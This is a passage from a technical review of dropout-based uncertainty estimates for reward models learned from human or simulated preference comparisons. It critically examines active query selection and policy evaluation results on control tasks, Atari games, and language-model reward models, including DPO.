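Choosing close calls can be a reasonable strategy because they maximise the factor $p(1-p)$ in the approximate formula for information gain. Early in training, the posterior variance is high in every direction, so this factor matters a good deal, and the mask noise $s$ adds a useful preference for clips that differ substantially.

As comparisons accumulate, differences in posterior variance come to outweigh differences in that factor. The factor is only about 25 times larger at even odds than at odds of 99 to 1, whereas after 10,000 comparisons in the speed-and-height example, the posterior variance was 2,500 times larger for height than for speed. By then the variance should decide which pair to ask about, but dropout doesn't track it.

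Asking about close calls also works better when labels have no noise. If a program always prefers the clip with the higher true reward, a close call means only that the reward model hasn't yet learned which clip that is, and one label settles it. The loop can't waste questions on pairs that labellers disagree about, because there are none. Experiments with this kind of simulated labeller therefore don't test whether the dropout spread reflects label noise rather than ignorance.

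Foong and colleagues acknowledge that active learning with approximate Bayesian networks has often beaten random choice, citing among other examples Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), who used dropout to choose images for labelling. This is evidence that dropout samples can pick useful examples. But a clear photograph of a digit has one correct label, which people seldom dispute. When a classifier is uncertain about such an image, more training would usually help, so a score based on close calls and a score based on ignorance select many of the same images. The two scores diverge for preferences, because reasonable people can keep disagreeing about a pair however many labels it has.

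Information gain subtracts label noise correctly only if the samples come from the posterior. With dropout samples, the subtraction leaves variation across masks, which on the familiar pair of summaries was over a hundred times what the posterior would give. The score is still low for pairs on which every mask predicts a near-tie.

### Annotators with different tastes

The confusion gets worse when several people with different tastes supply the labels. Suppose that 95 per cent of people prefer the shorter of two equally informative summaries, and 95 per cent prefer the more informative of two equally long ones. When annotators compare a short summary with a more informative one, half nearly always choose the short one and the other half the informative one. A single reward function can represent this split only as a tie, the same way it would represent annotators who had no preference.

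Suppose the reward model has one unit for brevity and one for information, with $q = ½$ and weights that fit the 95 per cent preferences. The whole network gives the short-against-informative pair a reward difference of 0, which correctly predicts an even split. The four dropout masks give differences of 0, +3, −3 and 0. The masks that give +3 and −3 resemble the two groups of annotators, and the information gain is 0.36 bits. Dropout thus treats a disagreement between people as ignorance about one shared reward function. If the weights don't change, the information gain stays at 0.36 bits however many people answer, because each group is right about its own preferences.

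Whether more labels could help depends on whether the designer records who gave each answer. Two answers from the same annotator agree about 90 per cent of the time, while answers from two randomly chosen annotators agree half the time. If the labels identify the annotators, a model with a separate reward for each person can learn someone's taste from a few comparisons, and much of the uncertainty about that person's next answer is epistemic. If the labels are anonymous, the same uncertainty is aleatoric. A single reward network trained on those labels has the same dropout spread whether or not they identify the annotators.

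## Results on control tasks and Atari games

The criticisms so far rest mostly on worked examples, toy regression problems and image classifiers. Three studies have tried dropout on rewards learned from comparisons of behaviour in mazes, simulated robot tasks and video games. Shin and colleagues, and Zhou and Biyik, used dropout samples to choose which comparisons to ask for, while Brown and colleagues used them to put a lower bound on the value of a finished policy. All three studies also ran ensembles, which helps to separate the faults of dropout from those of uncertainty estimates that take little compute in general.

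### Choosing comparisons from recordings

Shin and colleagues studied offline learning, in which the agent learns a policy from recordings of earlier behaviour, without any practice. They scored the pairs in their query loop with either seven separately trained networks or 30 last-layer dropout masks on a single network. After 5 to 15 rounds, they used the reward model to assign a reward to every step of the recordings, then trained a policy on them with advantage-weighted regression (AWR). AWR imitates the recorded actions, but gives more weight to those that led to more reward than expected. They used 10 comparisons in total for the smallest maze and 200 for the running robot.

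AWR can succeed without any reward information because it learns by imitation. If every reward is zero, it simply copies the recorded behaviour, which produces an expert policy when the recordings come from an expert. Shin and colleagues therefore ran AWR on 17 tasks with every reward set to zero or to the same constant. This made little difference on most tasks, but on five it lowered the score by at least 20 per cent of what was achievable. Only on those five does a good policy provide much evidence about the quality of the reward model.

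The table gives the results for those five tasks, averaged over three random seeds. A policy trained on the true reward scores 100 and a random policy scores 0. The constant-reward column shows the better of the zero-reward and constant-reward results, converted to the same scale.

| Task | Constant reward | Random queries | Ensemble disagreement | Dropout disagreement | Dropout information gain |
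|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 13 | 78 | 94 | 88 | 61 |
| Larger maze | −11 | 72 | 86 | 53 | 44 |
| Running robot | 80 | 96 | 114 | 84 | 92 |
| Merging traffic | −73 | 110 | 89 | 86 | 84 |
| Kitchen robot | 75 | 80 | 105 | 49 | 65 |

Dropout disagreement beat random queries only in the small maze, and dropout information gain did not beat them on any task. Ensemble disagreement beat them on four of the five tasks. Shin and colleagues write that it beat them on all five, but their numbers for merging traffic contradict this. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), an earlier workshop version with only these five tasks, makes the same claim and reports the same numbers.

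On the kitchen task, both dropout methods did worse than a constant reward, but this is the least reliable of the five tasks. The policy trained on the true reward earned a raw score of only about 0.3, so the 31-point gap between dropout disagreement and random queries is less than 0.1 in raw units.

Shin and colleagues report results for 16 tasks. Dropout disagreement beat random queries on 4 tasks and tied on 1, while ensemble disagreement beat random queries on 14. Three of dropout's four wins came on tasks where a constant reward does about as well as the true one. If dropout and random queries were equally good and the tasks were independent, dropout would win 4 or fewer of the 15 untied tasks about 6 per cent of the time. This is suggestive but not strong evidence that dropout was worse than random queries. Under the same assumptions, the ensemble would win 14 or more tasks only about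 0.2 per cent of the time.

With three seeds, the result on any single task can easily flip. Shin and colleagues also report interquartile means, which here give the middle run two thirds of the weight. By this measure, dropout disagreement lost to random queries in the small maze (82 against 90) and beat them in the kitchen (83 against 75), whereas the plain averages showed the opposite on both tasks. The overall picture stayed the same. Of the 15 tasks with interquartile means, dropout disagreement beat random queries on 5, while ensemble disagreement beat them on all 15, though by less than 1.5 points on seven.

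Even for ensembles, the advantage of active over random queries depended on the number of initial comparisons. On the running robot, it was larger with 50 than with 25 or 100. Shin and colleagues suggest that 25 were too few to train an ensemble whose disagreement was informative, and that 100 were enough to learn a good reward without actively choosing queries.

### Good rankings and weaker policies

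Dropout looks better in a direct test of the reward models. After ten rounds of queries, Shin and colleagues measured how often each model ranked a held-out pair of clips correctly:

| Task | Random queries | Ensemble disagreement | Dropout disagreement | Dropout information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 86.7% | 91.6% | 89.3% | 75.5% |
| Larger maze | 68.6% | 78.3% | 79.5% | 75.6% |
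| Hopping robot | 92.2% | 96.6% | 96.6% | 96.0% |
| Running robot | 87.3% | 94.2% | 92.7% | 91.3% |
| Merging traffic | 84.1% | 88.1% | 88.4% | 89.3% |
| Kitchen robot | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.0% | 98.6% |

Selecting queries by dropout disagreement beat selecting them at random on every task. Its average accuracy was 90.9 per cent, close to the ensemble's 91.2 per cent and above the 86.1 per cent for random queries. This is the best evidence in the three studies that dropout samples can pick useful comparisons.

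In the larger maze, the reward model trained on queries chosen by dropout disagreement ranked 11 per cent more of the held-out pairs correctly than one trained on random queries, yet it led to a policy that scored 19 points lower. One possible reason is that accuracy depends only on which clip gets the higher return, but AWR weights each action by an exponential function of its advantage, so the sizes of the rewards matter too. Another is that held-out pairs represent typical behaviour in the recordings, whereas a policy moves towards the states with the highest predicted reward, where a few errors can greatly reduce its score.

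The policy-training algorithm also affects the results. Shin and colleagues repeated the experiment with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which estimates the long-run reward of each action and lowers the estimates for actions that the recordings don't support. In the small maze, dropout disagreement scored 102 and dropout information gain 95, compared with 87 for random queries and 55 for ensemble disagreement. On the hopping robot, the two dropout methods scored 36 and 42, random queries 32 and ensemble disagreement 29. In the larger maze, however, dropout disagreement scored only 1.6, compared with 41 for random queries and 115 for ensemble information gain.

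Shin and colleagues conclude that dropout works better than ensembles under CQL, and suspect that query methods interact with policy training in complex ways. With swings this large and three seeds per result, a safer conclusion is that a policy's score is a poor way to compare query methods.

The results are also hard to interpret because dropout and ensembles share a random-query baseline, even though the two methods differ in how they fit the reward as well as in which pairs they select. When dropout does worse than the baseline, it may have selected uninformative pairs, or it may have learned less from informative ones.

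A small study with human labels suggests that the fit was at least partly to blame. Six participants each compared 100 random pairs of clips from the larger maze. The researchers collected all the answers in advance because an ensemble could not retrain fast enough between questions. Each method then selected 15 of a participant's 100 comparisons to train on. The average raw scores, on a task where the true reward gives 134.6, were:

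| Method | Average over participants | All 600 comparisons pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | 119.8 | 122.5 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 117.3 | 122.6 |
| Ensemble information gain | 116.8 | 103.6 |
| Dropout information gain | 109.6 | 106.9 |
| Dropout disagreement | 105.8 | 106.2 |

Both dropout methods scored below random queries for all six participants. Shin and colleagues argue that a pool of 100 pairs is too small for active selection to show a benefit. That would explain why the ensemble did no better than random choice, but not why dropout did 10 to 14 points worse, since a method with few pairs to choose from should score close to random. Either dropout picked unusually bad comparisons, or the dropout network learned less from the comparisons it had.

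### Comparing dropout with itself

Zhou and Biyik separated these two explanations by running every method twice, once with comparisons the method selected and once with random ones. The two dropout versions use the same network, masks and training procedure, so they differ only in how the comparisons are chosen.

The experiments used 12 tasks from the same public collection of recordings, including running, hopping and walking robots, mazes, and a robot hand that twirls a pen. Each model started with 8 labelled comparisons and then received 60 more, one at a time, with 12 random seeds per task. Dropout used a rate of 0.3 and 100 masks, and the ensemble had five members. The simulated labeller drew its answers from the Bradley-Terry model, so 5 to 15 per cent of labels favoured the worse clip. Unlike Shin and colleagues' error-free labels, these labels make it possible to detect a method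 that wastes questions on clips of nearly equal quality.

The comparison included three other approximations to the posterior. The first was a Laplace approximation over the whole network. The second sampled the last layer's weights by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which is slow but can approximate a posterior very closely. The third was Zhou and Biyik's own method, a Kalman filter that keeps a Gaussian posterior over 200 directions in the space of network weights and updates it after each answer.

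The researchers measured each model's log-likelihood on 3,000 held-out comparisons, which is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. They computed the normalised area under the curve of log-likelihood against number of labels, which reflects both how fast a model learns and how good it is at the end. The table combines the differences they report, relative to the active Kalman filter, which is set to zero. All five methods chose comparisons by information gain.

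| Method | Selected comparisons | Random comparisons | Gain from selection | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | 0 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| MCMC on the last layer | −0.01 | −0.04 | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Ensemble | −0.05 | −0.17 | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | −0.21 | −0.25 | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Dropout | −0.25 | −0.23 | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Dropout was the only method that did worse with its own choices than with random ones. Its p-value of 0.825 is the probability of a gain at least this large if selection made no difference, so there is no sign of a benefit. The result doesn't show harm either, because a test for harm would give a p-value of about 0.175. Zhou and Biyik put the lower confidence limit for dropout's gain at −0.05. If the uncertainty is roughly symmetric, the upper limit is about 0.01, which rules out a gain close to the ensemble's 0.12.

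The table also shows how much of dropout's deficit comes from the fit. The ensemble was 0.06 ahead of dropout with random comparisons and 0.20 ahead with selected ones, so more than two thirds of its lead came from choosing better comparisons. The Kalman filter was already 0.22 ahead of dropout with random comparisons and 0.25 ahead with selected ones, so most of its lead came from a better fit.

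Zhou and Biyik are inconsistent about dropout. In discussing these tests, they write that dropout "completely fails" to outperform its random version. But in an appendix on other ways of scoring comparisons, they write that information gain made the active version of every method outperform its random version. The statistical tests support the first claim, and they don't show a clear gain for the Kalman filter either.

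Information gain was probably the score most favourable to dropout. When Zhou and Biyik replaced it with disagreement or entropy, even the Kalman filter and MCMC no longer beat their versions that selected queries at random.

### A poor fit or poor samples

Dropout's final log-likelihoods were low, ranging from −0.61 to −0.82 and averaging −0.71 in the experiment that varied the number of masks, with three seeds per setting. The ensemble's ranged from −0.31 to −0.54, and the Kalman filter's from −0.22 to −0.29. A model that gives every clip a 50 per cent chance of winning scores −0.693 in natural logarithms, so dropout seems to have predicted preferences no better than chance after 68 comparisons.

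This assumes the logarithms are natural. Zhou and Biyik specify base 2 for information gain but give no base for the log-likelihood. In base 2, a coin flip would score −1 and dropout would do modestly better. Software for training neural networks normally uses natural logarithms, so the interpretation less favorable to dropout is more likely.

A coin-flip score doesn't necessarily mean that the model ranks clips at random. Suppose a model ranks 85 per cent of pairs correctly but always gives its preferred clip a 99 per cent chance of winning. Its log-likelihood is

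$$0.85 \ln 0.99 + 0.15 \ln 0.01 = -0.70.$$

This model would rank clips well but be far too confident. The scores below −0.693, which is what a coin flip would score, also suggest overconfidence. A model that favours the right clip too weakly still beats a coin flip on average, so a model that does worse must be confidently wrong about some pairs. This can easily happen with few labels, because a clip's return is the sum of its rewards over 50 steps. An error of 0.1 per step becomes an error of 5 in the return, enough to move a predicted preference from 50 to 99 per cent.

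The policy results also fit this explanation. Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the rewards from all five methods, averaged over each method's samples. All the policies performed about equally well, matching policies trained on the true reward or falling slightly short of them. The training procedure rescaled the rewards first, so a reward function with sensible rankings but exaggerated differences would have done little damage. On some of these recordings, though, a policy may hardly need a reward at all. Neither ranking accuracy nor likelihood reliably predicted how well a policy performed. Shin and colleagues found that dropout ranked about as accurately as the ensemble but produced worse policies, while Zhou and Biyik found similar policy performance despite large differences in likelihood.

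Some of the poor fit may come from the set-up, and a better-tuned dropout network might have scored higher. Zhou and Biyik tried a range of noise settings for their own filter but used one dropout rate throughout. Dropout, the ensemble and the Laplace approximation, which rely on gradient descent, also needed many training steps. All three failed to fit the comparisons when the researchers cut the number of steps to match the filter's computing budget.

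Poor fit can't fully explain why dropout failed to choose good comparisons. With random comparisons, the Laplace approximation fitted slightly worse than dropout, yet it gained 0.04 from selection. The ensemble fitted only slightly better than dropout and gained 0.12. The dropout samples seem to have been a poor guide to what the model had not yet learned, as one would expect if they disagree mostly on pairs with nearly equal predicted rewards.

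Dropout did no better in additional experiments. On three tasks where the reward model took images as input and started with 150 labelled comparisons, the Kalman filter and the ensemble performed about equally well and dropout did worse. On a walking-robot task, Zhou and Biyik tested whether predicted probabilities matched the actual frequencies. The filter had the lowest calibration error, and the active ensemble had the lowest Brier score, which averages the squared errors of the predicted probabilities.

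With labels from crowdworkers, no method fitted the comparisons well, and none did better with selected comparisons than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the workers had different preferences, which a single reward function can't represent. For Shin and colleagues' participants, choosing queries at random also did at least as well on average as any other method. Differing preferences can't explain that result, because each reward model learned from one person.

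### Judging Atari policies

Brown and colleagues wanted to judge how good a policy is without access to the true reward. For each of five Atari games, they ranked 12 recordings of mediocre play by score, which gives 66 comparisons. They hid the scores themselves from the reward models. Their main method, Bayesian REX, first trains a network to produce 64 features of the screen. It then freezes the features and uses MCMC to draw 200,000 samples of the last layer's weights, much as one would for a linear reward.

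The dropout baseline used 50 last-layer masks at a rate of 0.5. Brown and colleagues used each method to evaluate several policies, playing 100 games with each policy. They computed the mean predicted return and the fifth percentile, a cautious estimate that 95 per cent of the predictions exceed. Policies A to D came from successive stages of an agent trained with the real score, so D was the best of the four. Another policy, No-Op, never pressed a button. It scored nothing, but in some games it survived until the emulator stopped after 99,994 steps.

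Dropout put policies A to D in the correct order in all five games, by both the mean and the fifth percentile. Bayesian REX made one mistake, reversing two almost equally good policies in Seaquest. The ensemble's mean predictions were out of order in three games. This test is fairly easy because better players usually survive longer, so ranking the policies by game length gives nearly the same order.

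No-Op is a better test because it breaks the link between survival and skill. The table compares its fifth percentile with that of D, which should be higher in every game:

| Game | Dropout, No-Op | Dropout, policy D | Bayesian REX, No-Op | Bayesian REX, policy D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | −3,386 | 11 | −1,557 | 32 |
| Breakout | 3,912 | 29 | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| Enduro | 850 | 422 | −32 | 193 |
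| Seaquest | 10,479 | 214 | 843 | 25 |
| Space Invaders | −8.6 | 16 | 3.8 | 64 |

Dropout rated No-Op above D in three games, and Bayesian REX did so in one. In Breakout and Seaquest, the dropout model's fifth percentile for No-Op was 65 per cent of the mean. If every mask gives a small positive reward at each step, a longer game raises all the predictions together, so the fifth percentile doesn't guard against a policy that merely stalls. In Enduro, a racing game, No-Op lasted no longer than the other policies, so game length can't explain the error. The learned reward was higher for doing nothing, and the samples varied too little to reveal the mistake.

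Uncertainty contributed little to dropout's correct result on Space Invaders, because No-Op already had the lowest mean prediction, as a player who does nothing soon gets shot. Beam Rider is the only game in which the spread corrected a misleading mean, which was 171 for No-Op and 64 for D. But in the same game, two policies trained on Bayesian REX's rewards scored more than 5,000 points, about twice as many as D, and dropout gave them fifth percentiles of −89 and −149. Someone choosing by the lower bound would have rejected both in favour of D. Bayesian REX made a similar mistake in Breakout, where it gave a policy that scored 401 a fifth percentile of −370.

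Bayesian REX's advantage in Breakout may also be smaller than it looks. Its No-Op games lasted 7,000 steps, while those in the dropout test lasted 99,994. If the reward per step stayed the same, the longer games would raise No-Op's fifth percentile from 1.0 to about 14, above D's 6.2. In Seaquest, Brown and colleagues corrected the error by adding a single No-Op recording, ranked below the others, which lowered No-Op's fifth percentile from 843 to −578.

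The ensemble gave No-Op the lowest mean in every game. Its fifth percentiles ranked policies A to D correctly in Space Invaders and almost correctly in Enduro, but they were misleading in the other three games. In Beam Rider, for example, they put D well below A. Brown and colleagues subtracted a reference return from the ensemble's predictions but not from dropout's, so the two sets of bounds cannot be compared directly.

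### Training Atari policies

Brown and colleagues also trained new agents on each method's learned reward. The table shows the agents' true scores, averaged over 30 games. The scores for Bayesian REX are given as a range because they trained one agent on the average reward function and another on the most probable one.

| Game | Best recording | Bayesian REX | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
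| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505–5,870 | 5,925 | 7,243 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391–393 | 254 | 53 |
| Enduro | 84 | 135–488 | 282 | 112 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 606–735 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 961–1,119 | 1,165 | 388 |

Dropout did best in Beam Rider and had or tied for the lowest score in every other game. It still beat the best recording in Breakout and Enduro. The standard deviations measure variation between games, not between training runs, so the Beam Rider result might not hold after retraining.

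These scores measure how well the dropout network learned a reward, but they provide little evidence about the spread across masks, because an agent needs only one reward function to train on. The networks being compared were also trained differently, since Bayesian REX learned its features partly from extra tasks, such as predicting which action the player took between two screens, and the dropout network did not.

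When Brown and colleagues removed the extra tasks in an ablation, Bayesian REX still scored at least 390 in Breakout, 473 in Enduro, 671 in Seaquest and 1,396 in Space Invaders. The lack of those tasks therefore doesn't explain dropout's low scores in these games. For most games, Bayesian REX also trained its features on 60,000 pairs of short snippets cut from the recordings, whereas the dropout network trained on whole games. Dropout's low scores may partly reflect this difference in training data rather than the masks.

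Brown and colleagues conclude that dropout "appears to work sometimes in practice" and cite Osband's argument that dropout samples do not concentrate as the amount of data grows.

### Where the results agree

In all three studies, the variation across masks added little to a single reward function. Dropout networks could rank ordinary behaviour well, including the held-out clips and policies A to D. But selecting comparisons by the spread across masks did not reliably produce better policies or predictions than random selection, and the lower bound corrected a misleading average in only one Atari game. Ensembles were also unreliable, especially with human labels and as lower bounds, but they gave clearer gains than dropout in both studies of query selection.

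The studies also all used very few labels: 10 to 200 comparisons for the tasks where Shin and colleagues' results are most informative, 68 in Zhou and Biyik's main experiments, and 66 per Atari game. Dropout's results were therefore weak even at a scale where its best-known theoretical flaw, a spread that fails to shrink as comparisons accumulate, should do relatively little harm. In the earlier speed example, a dropout rate of 0.3 would make the standard deviation about twice the posterior's after 68 comparisons, but 25 times the posterior's after 10,000.

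## Dropout in reward models for language models

Shin and colleagues could train seven separate reward networks because the networks were small and trained from scratch. A reward model for text usually starts from a pretrained language model with hundreds of millions or billions of parameters. Fine-tuning such a model on comparisons takes a lot of compute, and a full ensemble repeats the fine-tuning for every member. Dropout needs only one fine-tuned model, usually with masks applied just before the final layer.

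Starting from a pretrained model also affects the uncertainty estimates, and Gleave and Irving suspect that this is why their ensemble was no better than random at choosing comparisons of summaries. To test the estimates directly, they replaced the human labels with samples from a model trained on the full dataset, so they knew the true preference probabilities. The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its error rose from 0.25 with three members to only 0.36 with 42. The ensemble therefore estimated its epistemic uncertainty poorly, even though its average predictions were well calibrated. When the average prediction was 70 per cent, people agreed about 70 per cent of the time.

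Gleave and Irving suggest pretraining several language models, or building uncertainty into pretraining, for instance with dropout. Last-layer dropout adds masks only after pretraining, so it doesn't build uncertainty into that stage.

### The reward implicit in a language model

*Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023) applies dropout without training a separate reward model. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO) (Rafailov and colleagues, 2023), which adjusts the language model itself until its probabilities account for people's choices.

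Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the language model gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$ before this training, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability after it. The usual goal of reinforcement learning on text is a high reward minus a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty, a model $\pi$ is optimal for the reward

$$r(x,y) = \gamma \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \gamma \log Z(x).$$

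The last term depends on the prompt but not on the response. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so it cancels:

$$P(A \succ B) = \text{sigmoid}\left(\gamma \log \frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \gamma \log \frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)}\right).$$

DPO puts this probability into the usual cross-entropy loss and trains $\pi$ directly. The scaled log-ratio is the implicit reward.

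With dropout before the final layer, $K$ masks turn one trained model into $K$ models $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$, and so into $K$ implicit rewards. The reference model has no masks. Suppose that $\gamma = 0.1$ and three masks give these results:

| Mask | Log-ratio, A | Log-ratio, B | Reward, A | Reward, B | Difference | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
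| 2 | 7 | −8 | 0.7 | −0.8 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 3 | 11 | −3 | 1.1 | −0.3 | 1.4 | 80% |

The rewards of A and B vary a good deal, but they rise and fall together, so their difference hardly varies. This can easily happen with DPO because each model's probabilities sum to 1. If a mask makes some third response more likely, other responses must become less likely. If those include both A and B, both rewards fall, regardless of which of the two is better.

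Mehta and colleagues nevertheless compute bounds for each response separately, and *RewardUQ* follows them. The upper bound on the chance that A wins combines the highest plausible reward for A with the lowest for B, and the lower bound does the reverse. With bounds two standard deviations wide on each side, the values in the table give a range of 63 to 92 per cent. Using the standard deviation of the reward difference instead gives 79 to 83 per cent. The wider range is a safe worst case, but it can make a comparison look uncertain even when all the masks give similar predictions for it.

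Mehta and colleagues' bounds are wider still because they add up the standard deviations of a response's tokens, which are words or parts of words. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and they compute the standard deviation of each of these across masks. (Their printed formula for the standard deviation omits the subtraction of the mean, presumably by mistake.) For 100 tokens with a standard deviation of 0.1 each, the sum is 10. That is the correct standard deviation for the whole response only if the tokens' log-probabilities are perfectly correlated. If they were independent, it would be 1. The true value depends on the model and lies between these for most texts.

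The designer also chooses the overall spread of the approximate posterior. Mehta and colleagues use a dropout rate of 0.05 and multiply the spread by 4. For fixed weights and small variations, the last-layer formula gives about the same spread for a dropout rate of 0.5 with no multiplier.

### Choosing prompts and responses

Mehta and colleagues use their bounds to decide which prompts to ask about and which responses to show. For each response sampled from the current model, they estimate upper and lower bounds on the chance that it would beat a typical response from the starting model. A prompt's score is the highest upper bound among its responses minus the highest lower bound.

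If a prompt has two sampled responses whose chances lie between 50 and 60 per cent and between 20 and 90 per cent, its score is 90 − 50 = 40 points, since the second response might be much better or much worse than the first. If the ranges are 70 to 80 and 10 to 60 per cent, the score is only 80 − 70 = 10 points, because the second response can't be the better one, even though its range is wide. The rule therefore ignores uncertainty that would not change which response the model should give. Disagreement, entropy and information gain do not take this into account.

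In each round the algorithm draws 96 prompts and keeps the 32 with the highest scores. For each of these it pairs the response that has the highest upper bound with a random response from the starting model, obtains a label, and takes a training step. Because the algorithm keeps a third of a random draw, no type of prompt can become more than three times as common among the labels as it is in the pool, which limits both the benefit of selection and the harm from misleading scores.

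Mehta and colleagues prove that a related algorithm finds a good policy for small problems. The policy's shortfall on the worst prompt decreases roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ comparisons, apart from a factor that grows slowly. The proof uses kernel regression, whose uncertainty must shrink as data accumulate, and bounds the total uncertainty over all the queries. Dropout offers no such bound, so the guarantee does not extend to the language-model version.

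The experiments on language models covered eight pairings of a model (GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B or Llama-3-8B) with a dataset. Two of the four datasets already existed, one of conversations with an assistant and one of Reddit posts with their comments. The researchers built the other two from 28,000 requests for haikus and 217,000 questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. GPT-4o-mini labelled the comparisons during training, and GPT-4o judged how often the trained model's responses beat the starting model's.

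Active selection generally beat random selection, especially late in training. The researchers put the improvement at over 13 per cent, but describe the results as "somewhat noisy with high standard error" because they couldn't run many random seeds. On the quiz questions, they gave a higher reward for a blank answer than for a wrong one. The model trained with active selection abstained more often when it would have been wrong, but models trained with either method rarely abstained.

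### Whether dropout produced the gain

None of these experiments isolates the effect of dropout. The active method differs from the random baseline in both its prompts and its responses, since it picks the most promising of several candidate responses. This choice might help even if the spread were meaningless. If the spread were zero, every prompt would have the same score, but the algorithm would still show the response with the highest estimated reward.

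In a second, more relevant set of experiments, Mehta and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on existing pairs of responses, so the algorithm could choose prompts but not new responses. Their rule did better than random choice and better than choosing the prompts whose responses had the most variable log-probabilities. Both their rule and the variability-based one probably used dropout to estimate uncertainty. If so, the result is evidence for the rule but not for dropout. In early tests, they also estimated uncertainty with an epistemic network, a small added network with a random input. It performed about as well as dropout, but they kept dropout because it used less memory.

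Mehta and colleagues also checked whether the spread reflects the model's knowledge. On 20,560 quiz questions, they measured how much the log-probability of each answer varied across dropout masks. The log-probabilities of incorrect answers varied most. When the model left a question blank, the log-probability of the blank answer varied very little, while that of even the correct answer varied a lot. They conclude that the spread is at least correlated with knowledge.

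But a log-probability varies less when the probability is high, whatever the reason. Let $z$ be a token's score relative to all the alternatives combined, so that its probability is $p = \text{sigmoid}(z)$. The derivative of $\log p$ with respect to $z$ is $1-p$, so if the masks move $z$ by a standard deviation $s$, they move $\log p$ by about

$$(1-p)\,s.$$

At $p = 0.99$ this is $0.01s$, and at $p = 0.1$ it is $0.9s$, 90 times as much for the same mask noise. A model that gives correct answers a higher probability than incorrect ones would therefore show much the same pattern, even if $s$ were the same for every answer. Length may also contribute, because the check sums variances over tokens and a blank answer has hardly any tokens. A single run without masks already provides the probability, so a useful test would compare answers of equal probability and length.

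### Four methods on one benchmark

*RewardUQ* compares dropout on DPO rewards with three other methods. The dropout method uses 20 masks on a fully fine-tuned model. The first alternative is a Bayesian linear head, which applies the Laplace approximation to a linear reward on frozen features. The second is an ensemble of 20 small networks, also trained on frozen features. The third is an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights in every layer of the language model.

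The researchers started from six general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and four Skywork models with up to 8 billion, which had already been fine-tuned as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. Dropout and the LoRA ensemble needed more computing power, so the researchers ran them only on the six models with up to 4 billion parameters. They trained on UltraFeedback, which has about 62,000 comparisons, and two other datasets with 77,000 and 273,000. They tested on RewardBench, a public benchmark that covers chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

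They call a prediction confident when the reward intervals of the two responses do not overlap. If $a$ is the share of comparisons that a model predicts correctly, $t$ the share on which it is confident and right, and $e$ the share on which it is confident and wrong, the ranking score is

$$\frac{t}{a + 0.2(1-a)} - \frac{e}{(1-a) + 0.2a}.$$

This score rewards accuracy as well as good uncertainty estimates. Three made-up models illustrate the effect:

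| Model | Accuracy | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, with no uncertainty estimate | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.62 |
| Less accurate, with useful uncertainty | 80% | 60% | 5% | 0.58 |
| Less accurate, with no uncertainty estimate | 80% | 80% | 20% | 0.40 |

Useful uncertainty raises the score at equal accuracy, but a model that is always confident can still win by being right more often.

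The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, although the ensemble of small networks beat it after training on UltraFeedback. Part of the linear head's lead comes from the larger models, where that ensemble was its only competitor. The choice of starting model mattered most. Methods with frozen features did much better when they started from a Skywork model than from a general-purpose one.

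When the starting point was a general-purpose model, dropout and the LoRA ensemble outscored both methods with frozen features. This is the most favourable result for dropout in the comparison, but the researchers attribute it to fine-tuning. Dropout and the LoRA ensemble can both adapt the features to the task, so they depend less on how suitable the features were at the start. Testing whether the dropout masks contributed would require comparing the same fine-tuned model with and without them, or with a different uncertainty estimate.

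The settings used for dropout may also have been poor. For all six models, the best configuration used the highest learning rate and the lowest $\gamma$ in the search, and for four of them it also used the highest dropout rate, 0.1, so better values may lie outside the range searched. With the chosen $\gamma$ of 0.01, the log-ratios of two responses must differ by 100 for the model to predict a 73 per cent probability that one is preferred to the other.

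The methods differed little in calibration. The average gap between predicted and actual preference rates was typically below 0.10, and the corresponding error for the bounds was typically below 0.04. But the error for the bounds counts only how far an actual rate falls outside them, so bounds of 0 and 100 per cent on every comparison would have an error of zero. A low error therefore means that the intervals were rarely too narrow, but it doesn't show whether they were too wide.

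*RewardUQ* doesn't test whether any of the methods helps choose comparisons. Its three training sets also came from different sources, so comparing results across them can't show whether dropout's spread shrinks as labels are added.

### Weighting data that already have labels

Dropout can also help to decide how much each existing label should count. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DORM*, give more weight to examples on which the reward model is uncertain, and less to those whose labels look wrong. Their reward model learns from ratings by regression, with comparisons converted into ratings, so it doesn't use the Bradley-Terry loss. The initial weight of an example is

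$$\exp(u - c\,m), \qquad m = \frac{|\text{label} - \text{mean prediction}|}{\text{highest prediction} - \text{lowest prediction}},$$

where $u$ is the variance across dropout passes, $m$ measures the mismatch with the label, and $c$ is a constant. A second stage then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a separate set of trusted examples.

The mismatch $m$ depends on the number of passes because its denominator contains the range. For roughly Gaussian predictions, the expected range is about 3.1 standard deviations with 10 passes and 5.0 with 100. Going from 10 to 100 passes would therefore cut $m$ by almost 40 per cent, even with the same model and label.

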